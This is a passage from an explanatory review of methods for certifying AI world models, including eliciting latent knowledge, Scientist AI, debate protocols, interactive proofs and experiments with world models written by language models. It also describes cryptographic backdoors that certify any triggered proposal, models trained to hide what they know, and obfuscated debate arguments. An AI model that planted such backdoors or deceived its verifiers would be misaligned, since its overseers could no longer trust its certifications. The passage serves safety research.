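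They had more hope for penalising computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but they could still describe a case in which the penalty fails. They reject any method that fails in a single plausible case, which is a very strict standard, so their counterexamples do not show that these methods would usually fail.

### Why better-informed people may not be enough

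People could try to label harder cases. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. A human operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the labels, a reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer who checks all 100 would get every label right, and it would still miss a weakness that depends on physics no human knows.

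AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the problem would remain unless people learned everything the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would be practical, because training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than working out an explanation people can understand. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

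Their most ambitious idea comes closest to a certifying world model. People would adopt the best predictive model themselves, as an explicit network of variables and probabilities, and could inspect everything in it. But the model might have no variable for the diamond. It might instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there, or use concepts that match nothing people recognise. People would then still have to work out which combination of variables means "the diamond is in the vault", even though the model was completely open and its predictions were excellent.

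Christiano and colleagues think people might recognise the right match quickly once they saw it, but had no procedure for finding it in every possible model. Being able to inspect a model is therefore not enough for a safety specification, which requires being able to say what the model's variables mean.

### What the harm variable stands for

Suppose a power grid's specification requires that no line overheat. Each line has a temperature alarm, and an AI system learns a model from the operators' records. The model contains a variable named "overheated", which might stand for the temperature of the line or for whether the alarm goes off. The two agree in every record from a working alarm.

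The verifier can now prove that a proposal never makes "overheated" true. If the variable stands for the alarm, the proof shows only that the alarm will stay silent. A proposal that melts a line whose alarm is broken would pass, even though the proof is valid and the model predicts the alarm perfectly. Sound overapproximation does not solve this, because it assumes a correct translation from real states into the model's terms, and the difficulty is finding that translation.

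Ryan Greenblatt raised this point in his exchange with Joar Skalse. He divided the task into getting access to all the important latent variables of a model that predicts as well as the AI, and defining harm in terms of those variables. He thought people could mostly handle the definition by hand, but that getting access to the variables was the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge.

Skalse agreed that people would probably have to solve this problem, or something like it, if they trained a black box to predict raw sensor data and then tried to extract its latent variables. He was not optimistic about that, but he thought people could instead train a black box to directly predict the variables in the definition of harm, or write a readable model with the help of language models.

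The argument still applies if the network is trained directly on the harm variables. Someone has to supply values for those variables during training, and if the values come from human judgement, the network can learn to predict that judgement instead of the harm itself. Skalse said it would be easy to tell whether such a model "thinks" that harm would occur, but this is true only if its harm output represents actual harm. He did warn that people might not trust such a model much without a theoretical guarantee about what it had learned.

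A much better reply is to write a readable model. If the model calculates a line's temperature from its current, its resistance and the wind, an engineer can see from the equations that the variable means temperature. The alarm would be a separate variable, with its own equation that includes the chance that the alarm breaks. This works well where people already have the right concepts, but is less helpful for a biological model that needs new ones. An AI system can also give a variable a reassuring name while its equations compute something else. People would have to check the equations, so the reply depends on whether they can understand them.

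### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, has proposed a design called Scientist AI that tries to build this separation into training. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI is meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. Its world model generates many causal theories and weights each by how well it explains the data. An inference machine then answers questions with probabilities that take all the theories into account.

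For example, suppose the system has three theories about how households respond to a cut in electricity prices, with weights of 70%, 25% and 5%. Under these theories, the chance that a proposed price cut overheats a line is 0.1%, 1% and 60%. The overall chance is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0332

or about 3.3%. A system that used only its favourite theory would report 0.1%. Nearly all the risk comes from a theory that is probably false, and a cautious operator would want to hear about it.

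Greenblatt doubted that this weighting would add much. He thought an ordinary collection of readable predictors would do nearly as well, and that making them readable was the hard part. He also asked how a system could act if it had to be cautious about a million theories. Skalse replied that theories can differ in detail and still agree on what matters. Any particular floor plan is extremely unlikely for a random building, but the building almost certainly has a door. That is a fair answer about caution, but if all the theories use "overheated" to mean the alarm, averaging them would preserve the mistake.

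The design is meant to keep theories interpretable by expressing them as statements in ordinary or formal language, linked by cause and effect. People could ask for the reasons behind an answer, and then for the reasons behind those. The training data also separate what someone said from what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which most text enters the data as a record that a particular source made a claim, and only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts. When the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the system learns that the society said so and treats the claim itself as a latent variable that may be false.

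A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could account for each record, and these must include the claim itself. To explain why ten chemists wrote that a compound is toxic, the system therefore has to estimate how likely the compound is to be toxic. People can then ask about the compound rather than about what a chemist would say.

This directly addresses the human simulator. A question about human opinion has its own wording, so the plain question can mean something other than what people believe. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will come to mean the truth, because that is the simplest meaning that fits the data. One fact about a compound can explain measurements, articles in several languages and arguments between experts, while a distorted meaning would fit only some of these records.

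That is plausible for toxicity, where opinions and measurements sometimes conflict and later evidence settles which is right. It is less convincing for a kind of harm that nobody in the data has detected, because informed opinion and measurement would then agree and both be wrong. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. The two papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward, and are not simply opposed. The impossibility theorem concerns training that does not favour one optimal system over another, whereas Bengio and colleagues are betting that a preference for economical explanations will favour the honest one. Nobody has yet tested this on a working Scientist AI.

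### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop the design, has produced a theorem about the risk that training creates a dangerous predictor. Here "dangerous" means that the predictor would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit, even when a guardrail withholds answers that the predictor itself considers too risky. The bound is

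P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by roughly how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. Training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the illustration could mislead, because the human simulator's single mistake about what "harm" means produces an error every time people would miss the harm.

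Bengio and colleagues expect large coordinated errors to show up as a poor fit to the training objective, but they concede that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data. If those data contain too little information to recognise a hazard, the theorem offers no protection against it.

They therefore describe the problem of latent knowledge as "only partially mitigated", since the system might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. Withholding knowledge is safer than lying, but the assurance that the system will not lie still depends on its statements meaning what people take them to mean.

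The evidence remains theoretical, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes experiments that could test the assumptions but reports no results. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the work would need a lot of engineering and more computing power over the next year or two. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions.

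Even with a finished system, people would have to describe the harm they want to avoid. Bengio and colleagues admit that a description able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope an imperfect description will be enough, because the system can consider several readings of it and act cautiously. People would also have to set the acceptable level of risk and make sure that the data correctly separate facts from claims, a task for which no finished method exists.

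Finally, they would have to check that plain statements have their ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the same question in other words or languages, looking for contradictions, and comparing answers about the world with answers about what people say. These tests are valuable because people can run them without knowing the right answer. If the system gives a 2% chance that a line will overheat when asked in English and 40% when asked in French, something is wrong. Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a human simulator could also learn to be consistent, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out when they considered a similar test.

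### Experiments on getting models to report what they know

Current language models sometimes contain information that their answers leave out. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple probes, which read a model's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. The size of the gap depends on the task. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared probes with ordinary prompts on tests of analogy. For rhetorical analogies, probes found information in open models that prompts missed, but for analogies between stories the two methods gave similar results. Two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, matched the probes with prompts alone, scoring 0.90 and 0.91. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from weaker models failing to use information they contain, a problem that better models may fix.

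Probes do not avoid the problem of the two reporters. A probe trained on human judgements can learn to detect what people would believe, just as a reporter can.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to extract the secrets was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to its internal workings. It is encouraging that such a simple method works, but the researchers could recognise the right answers because they had chosen the secrets themselves. Each secret was also easy for a person to understand.

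*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the vault. A small language model saw a one-digit addition problem with a proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was right. The reward was modeled on a teacher who likes agreement. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the teacher was. If all levels of suggestibility are equally common, accepting a wrong answer also earns 1 point on average. A model that agrees with everything then scores as well as one that tells the truth, just as the two reporters score equally well.

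Harris and colleagues broke the tie by stating in each prompt how suggestible the teacher was. After training, they gave the model prompts stating that the teacher was not suggestible at all, a setting that appeared in none of the training prompts.

| Training | Wrongful agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the teacher | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
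| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Shuffled descriptions did not help, so the improvement came from the content of the descriptions and not from the extra text. However, the averages combine two very different results. In six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to follow them closely, but in the other three it kept agreeing with wrong answers.

This is evidence that a model can extend its behaviour to a better judge than any in its training. But the training included teachers who gave a larger reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so some of the rewards favoured truth over agreement. People could not supply such rewards for a theft that nobody can detect. Harris and colleagues could also pick out the three failed runs because they knew the correct sums. Someone who couldn't add would see nine models giving conflicting answers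 and would have to guess which were right.

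## Theorems on when a weaker party can check a stronger learner

People can sometimes check an answer they could never have found, and theoretical computer scientists have proved many theorems about when this is possible. These theorems usually involve a powerful prover, which may make false claims, and a weak verifier, which should accept only true ones.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a conversation in which the verifier asks questions that a liar would probably get wrong. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend is always right if the colours differ but can only guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing right 20 times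 in a row is about one in a million.

A proof system needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The woman gets both without seeing colour, but she has to hold the balls herself, because she would learn nothing if the friend held them and reported the results.

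Most interactive proofs concern a fixed input that both parties can read, such as a logical formula, but a claim about a world model is partly about the world. Cryptographic methods can prove that a company ran a training program as promised, but Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that this would not show that the resulting model is good. The company may have used skewed data, and even a correctly executed training run can produce a poor model.

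### Checking a learned model with less data than learning it

They therefore gave the verifier some data of its own. In their setting there is an unknown distribution of cases, each with a yes-or-no label. For a power grid, a case might be the present state of the grid, and the label might record whether a certain line overheats in the next minute. The prover proposes a prediction rule. The verifier can draw random, correctly labelled cases without the prover's help, and it should accept only if

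error of the rule ≤ lowest error in an agreed class of rules + ε

Checking is easy if everyone knows that the class contains a nearly perfect rule. The verifier tries the proposed rule on random cases and counts the errors. The number of cases it needs grows with 1/ε² but does not depend on how complicated the rule is. The number needed to learn the rule grows with d, the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Since d can be arbitrarily large, learning can take arbitrarily many more cases than checking.

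This is the most encouraging result for certifying world models, because it confirms that people can measure a model's error rate without understanding the model. A safety guarantee also depends on the error rate, not on whether a better model exists, so the easy test is often the one people need. But the test measures only average error, and checking for a very small ε takes an enormous number of cases.

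Checking is harder when no rule in the class is nearly perfect. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who wants $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can easily confirm the 80%, but that doesn't show whether another model would have reached 95%.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' solution, the prover supplies evidence that no rule in the class does much better. Suppose every rule in the class predicts overheating whenever the current exceeds some threshold. The prover reports that in 10% of all cases a line overheated while carrying less than 500 amps, and in another 10% a line stayed cool while carrying more than 600. A rule that gets any of the first group right must have a threshold below 500 amps, so it gets the whole second group wrong. Every rule therefore gets at least one of the two groups entirely wrong, which is an error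 rate of at least 10%. The verifier can confirm that the two percentages are about right by checking a modest number of random cases.

For a class that combines d such thresholds, the verifier can check all d pieces of evidence together with roughly √d cases, while learning takes roughly d. That protocol guarantees only an error close to twice the best possible. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor of two. They also proved that, for every class, a verifier that must work for any distribution needs at least on the order of √d labelled cases of its own. So if learning takes a million cases, checking takes at least around a thousand, ignoring constant factors and the dependence on ε.

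Sometimes a verifier needs about as much data as a learner would, regardless of what the prover knows. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class in which the best rule is the one whose errors fall on the rarest cases, and the verifier needs that much data to find out which cases are rare.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, found a much larger reduction in the number of labelled cases needed, under different conditions. If the honest prover has unlimited computing power and a fixed function determines every label, a constant number of labelled cases is enough for any class. The √d limit applies when identical cases can have different labels, so the two results are consistent. Grid records are closer to the setting of the √d limit, since identical readings can precede different outcomes when something unmeasured differs.

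### Checking a whole distribution

A world model predicts much more than one yes-or-no label. Mutreja and Shafer also considered a prover that describes a probability distribution over n outcomes. Learning the distribution takes on the order of n samples, but checking the description takes only about √n. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that verifying a learned rule and testing whether a distribution matches a description are, in general, closely related problems.

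The number of outcomes grows exponentially with the size of the system, and so does its square root. A grid of 50 switches, each open or closed, has 2⁵⁰ configurations, or about 10¹⁵, so the verifier needs about 2²⁵ samples, or 34 million. At one independent sample every four seconds, that would take a little over four years. With 100 switches, it would take about 140 million years.

These figures apply when the verifier knows nothing about how the switches depend on each other. If people know that the grid has two independent halves of 50 switches each, they can check each half separately, and the work falls back to 34 million samples per half. This is a mathematical argument for reviewing in parts. But someone has to establish that the halves are independent, and in 1996 disturbances spread across a grid that its planners had not expected to break up.

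Goldwasser and colleagues also studied a prover that can run experiments, choosing any input and observing its label, while the verifier sees only random cases, much like a regulator checking a company that owns a laboratory. For a broad family of functions that includes small decision trees, the verifier can tell the prover which experiments to run and mix in some whose results it already knows from its own random cases. A lying prover cannot tell which ones those are. The method assumes that every input is equally likely, so that the random cases blend in with the chosen experiments. Real grid states are far from equally likely, because most combinations of readings never occur.

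### What the verifier can sample in practice

These theorems assume almost nothing about the model, which can be completely opaque. But they require the verifier to have fresh, independent cases with correct labels, drawn from the distribution on which people will use the model.

Engineers can come close to this for a turbine on a test bench, and they can at least record many ordinary days on a power grid. They can't do the same for actions nobody has taken. For example, sampling what a new virus does to a population would mean releasing it. Correct labels are also hard to get, because people would label the perfect theft in the diamond vault as safe.

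The certified system also affects the distribution because it chooses its own actions and, like Skalse's chess program, may seek out the model's errors. The verifier could instead sample the actions the system proposes, but in many cases the only way to learn their correct labels would be to carry them out.

### Debate as a proof system

Debate replaces the single prover with two AI systems that have opposite goals. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed this method, hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

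One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 50,847,535 primes below one billion, which is one too many. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this for about 30 rounds, until a single number is left for the judge to test.

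Irving and colleagues proved that, when both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the debate transcript the judge must inspect, and argues that very few can be enough for complex questions.

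The same halving method works for a long deterministic simulation. Alice states what the simulated grid looks like at the end and halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. People could therefore use debate to check the predictions of a world model too large for them ever to run. However, the judge checks that last step against the model's own rules, so the debate doesn't show that the rules match the real grid. Irving and colleagues give the example that even clever debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals it. They also caution that the complexity results are only analogies for debates with human judges.

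### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false half. Real debaters can't always do this. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described long, complicated chains of argument that the honest side could not rebut simply, as summarised in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024).

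Factoring is an example of the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two different enormous primes. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to find out which one, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. He can only guess, so he usually fails to catch the false claim in that round. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and she can make this argument without doing the hard work of finding it.

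*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, even when the system in question behaves randomly. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which loses much of the efficiency of examining only one disputed point.

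Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the zooming but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the current version:

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
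4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, with larger rewards each round, until a person can judge what is left.

In the factoring example, Bob gives each interval a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't gain by correcting him, and her false argument earns her almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this in general with not too much more computing power than Alice. The extra computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the theorem is useful only if Alice makes a few at a time.

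### The stability assumption

An honest Alice can lose this game if her argument is too delicate, because Bob can be slightly too pessimistic about many subclaims at once. She is therefore guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem, and the 2026 version corrects the error. Protection against a dishonest Alice does not require stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

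Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show what ρ means in practice. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it. If Alice says 66 of them do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error, which corresponds to a ρ of about 4. If she says only 50 do, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob's chance falls to 2%. In the paper's own protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure.

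With a ρ of 4 and five levels of subclaims, each debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024 (4⁵). Checking every claim at the bottom level would mean checking about 9.5 billion (99⁵). Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, so other protocols of this kind need stability too.

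Unfortunately, safety claims tend to be as unstable as possible. "No line overheats" is false if even one line does, so for a grid with 1,000 lines ρ is 1,000, and random checking is no better than checking them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proof for precise claims and debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would suit guaranteed safe AI. The verifier could check the 1,000 lines, and debaters could argue over whether the records support an assumption such as the 30-megawatt limit on changes in demand. But a proof's conclusion is guaranteed only if all its assumptions are true, so people would have to settle each one separately, which is realistic for a dozen assumptions but not for a million.

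All these protocols also assume that the human judge is right about the small claims at the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. It would be a serious problem in the open world, because some of those small claims would concern measurements the judge had not made.

### When the AI knows more facts

The debate theorems treat an AI system as a faster computer than its judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI's main advantage is more likely to be that it has learned facts about the universe that people haven't. They doubt that any physical computer will solve the worst cases of the hardest problems these theorems cover. AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, appears to solve an intractable problem, but they think it has probably learned something about which cases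 occur in nature.

This objection is serious for world models. Debaters can break a long calculation into steps that a person can check. But if a prediction rests on a pattern in millions of measurements, they can only trace it back to those measurements, and the judge has to trust them or take new ones.

Lechner and colleagues add learning to the theory by modelling debaters that don't initially know which arguments the judge will accept. Each round, the debaters receive a question, propose a yes-or-no answer, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. For debaters that cooperate and use no randomness, the researchers define a "debate learning dimension", which equals the lowest limit on mistakes that the debaters can guarantee. They also give an example in which opposed debaters can get half of all answers wrong indefinitely, while cooperating debaters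 make at most one mistake. This example is a difficulty for the original proposal, which relies on opposition to expose lies.

Their result on fallible judges is more worrying. Suppose debaters with a perfect judge would make d mistakes before learning the truth. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus smaller terms. So if d is 50, each wrong verdict in a debate could lead to about 50 wrong answers.

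Even this model assumes that, apart from the k faulty rounds, the best arguments always lead the judge to the truth. That is plausible when the judge can look up or measure whatever the debaters dispute. If nobody knows how to detect some kind of harm, the judge would be wrong every time it came up, and k would have no limit.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

So far the verifier has only required a low average error, which a malicious builder can exploit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to turn any classifier into one that behaves normally except on inputs containing a secret signal.

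Their basic construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks the input's details for a hidden valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. A tester without the key who found an input on which the original and altered models give different answers would have forged a signature. Standard cryptographic assumptions rule that out for anyone with realistic computing power, so running more tests does not help.

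Reading the model's code would expose a signature check, but they also constructed backdoors that someone who can see the entire model cannot detect. To plant one, the builder uses the prescribed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with a hidden backdoor. The seller could offer tax evaders a service that triggers the backdoor with a small edit, such as changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", so that a fraudulent return is approved. A world model with such a backdoor could predict a safe outcome for any proposal containing the trigger. If the AI system that built the model also made the proposals, it could get any proposal certified.

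Unlike the theorems about sampling, this one holds fully in the open world, because its assumptions concern cryptography rather than nature. It shows that a malicious builder could hide a backdoor, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one. Models written as readable equations may still be checkable, because the construction for fully visible models concerns trained classifiers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

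Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that people can sometimes remove a backdoor they cannot detect. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100, and the program fails on 70 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 58, and asks for 70 + 58, which gives 28, and 25 − 58, which gives 67. The user then asks for 28 + 67 and gets 95, the right answer, without asking for 70 + 25 directly. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

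They extend this to learned models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get an uncorrupted answer for a suspicious input, the user queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates. An attacker cannot corrupt most random points without ruining the model's measured accuracy. The user doesn't need access to the model's internals, and needs new real-world data only to confirm that the model is accurate.

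In the basic version, a model with 100 inputs has to be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a degree on most cases to guarantee a clean answer within one degree. The guarantee also protects only against tampering. It ensures that the answer is essentially what a clean model would have given, which can still be wrong.

These methods make no security assumption about the model, but they require the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitably simple function, and the inputs to follow a known distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution. The heating of a single power line might meet these conditions, since it depends on the current in a simple way. A blackout probably would not, because one line touching a tree can change what happens to the whole grid.

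## Experiments on world models written by language models

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that language models could write the world models used for certification as readable programs. Language models can now write such programs cheaply, so researchers have begun to measure how often the programs are right. A world model can be malformed, for example if its probabilities for what happens next add up to 1.1. It can also be well formed but unfaithful, meaning that it describes a different situation from the one its users meant.

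### Games with a known reference

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn short descriptions into stochastic games. A stochastic game lists the players, possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each result and what each player can observe. The study covers 410 first attempts: 135 at nine games with fixed rules, 135 at open-ended situations such as dividing scarce resources, and 140 at culturally sensitive situations.

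The researchers checked the results in three ways. A mechanical audit tested whether each model ran and was internally consistent. A structural comparison matched its states, actions and transitions against a reference model, ignoring differences in naming. A semantic check looked for elements that the description requires and for additions it doesn't support.

Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean structural F1 score was 0.366. F1 combines coverage, the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, with precision, the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports:

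F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

Suppose a reference has 10 transitions and a generated model has 40, including 8 of those 10. Coverage is 80%, precision is 20%, and F1 is 0.32. Precision was lower than coverage for all five language models, so their errors on the games were mostly added structure rather than missing structure.

| Language model | Exact matches on games, out of 27 | Mean F1 on games | Open-ended models passing the mechanical audit, out of 27 |
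|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.171 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.498 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.472 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.409 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.270 | 16 |

F1 falls if a model splits one state into two, even if its predictions stay correct, so a score of 0.366 doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of a typical model is wrong. Three of ten simple models that the researchers wrote by hand to test their evaluator scored only 0.68 to 0.78, although they passed every other check. A looser comparison, which ignores how the pieces of structure connect, gave the game models an average of about 0.72. F1 also depended more on the game than on the language model, with game means ranging from 0.095 to 0.634. When all five language models differ from the same reference, the description may allow several reasonable models.

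### How an invented bid changes a safety result

Some of the errors were unambiguous. One game permits two bid levels, and its instructions rule out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3. That model, which had 101 states and an F1 of 0.038, passed the mechanical audit.

A hypothetical case shows how such errors can affect safety calculations, an effect Djaffal and colleagues did not measure. Suppose a robot is bidding against a person, the permitted bids are 0 and 1, and the safety specification says that the person must always be able to outbid the robot. The robot proposes to bid 1. This is unsafe in the real game because the person can only tie. In the generated model, however, the person can bid 2, so the verifier accepts a valid proof that the proposal is safe.

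The same error inflates empowerment, a measure of how much a person can influence what happens. In the simplest case, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. If each bid leads to a different outcome, the person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment in the real game and log₂ 4 = 2 bits in the generated one. The generated game would therefore meet a requirement of at least 1.5 bits that the real game fails.

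Added structure can make a world model allow for more than can really happen, as a sound overapproximation does. The extra possibilities are harmless when a specification forbids something, such as an overheated line, because they only make the proof harder. But an invented option can satisfy a specification that says people must be able to do something, so even a cautious model must never exaggerate what people can do when something goes wrong.

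Missing structure was the more common problem in the open-ended situations. Four of the five language models covered 21% to 38% of the structure the researchers' criteria called for, while Claude Opus 5 covered 72%. Its tendency to add detail, which hurt its score on the games, may therefore be useful where leaving out an affected person is the greater danger.

### Checks that need no reference

The structural comparison exposed the invented bids, but it relied on a reference that people had already written for a small game. A superhuman model of an open domain would have no such reference. If people had one, they could use it for certification and wouldn't need the AI's model.

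The mechanical audit and checks on the shape of a model's graph of states, such as how often it branches, don't require a reference model. But they don't show that the model describes the right situation. In an earlier trial, a local version of Qwen produced a game with a plausible graph but incorrect rewards and observations. The automated semantic checklist also works without a reference model, but someone has to write the criteria. It passed all 135 game models, including the one with the invented bids.

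People can also ask for several models of the same situation and compare them. Disagreement shows people where to look, but agreement is only weak evidence that the models are correct. Each language model attempted each game three times, giving 45 sets of three attempts. In 15 sets, the three attempts were structurally equivalent to each other, but they matched the reference in only 4 of those sets. In the other 11, the language model departed from the reference in the same way every time.

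People can also change one detail of a scenario and see what else changes. In one scenario, a workplace robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the researchers set the scene in India, Llama wrote a model in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. When they set it among Native Americans in the United States, the same complaint led to a chain of 16 states. Naming the country changed no language model's average semantic score across all the cultural scenarios by more than 0.019, so the checklist would not have revealed the effect.

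This test shows that the setting changed the model, but not whether the change was justified. Djaffal and colleagues planned to show such pairs to at least two people with the location labels removed, and to have people mark which features each scenario requires, permits or rules out. They had not yet run either exercise, so their semantic results are preliminary. Both exercises work only if people know what belongs in the model, which is a reasonable assumption for a workplace complaint but not for a new theory of disease.

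### Correcting a model against recorded games

In that study, the language models worked only from a description. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, instead gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules and five recorded games and asked it to write a simulator in Python. They turned every recorded move into a test and sent the errors back to the language model until the simulator passed or the budget ran out.

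This produced correct simulators for all five games without hidden information. Accuracy on new positions was at least 98% for four of the five games with hidden information. Gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, stayed below 80% even after 500 calls to the language model.

These results relied on recordings that revealed the hidden cards afterwards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried recordings that never revealed the hidden information. They could then test only whether the simulator's guesses about that information fitted what a player had seen, and even a perfect fit would not have shown that the guesses were right. In a bargaining game, the guesses passed every test during development but fitted only 67% of the observations in new games.

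Perfect accuracy on a test sample can mislead even when a game has no hidden information. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used a small chess-like game in which the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but roughly half of games between competent ones. The language model received a description of the game that omitted this rule, and the simulator it wrote had to predict every transition in a sample of random games.

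If a rule appears in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N independent games all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

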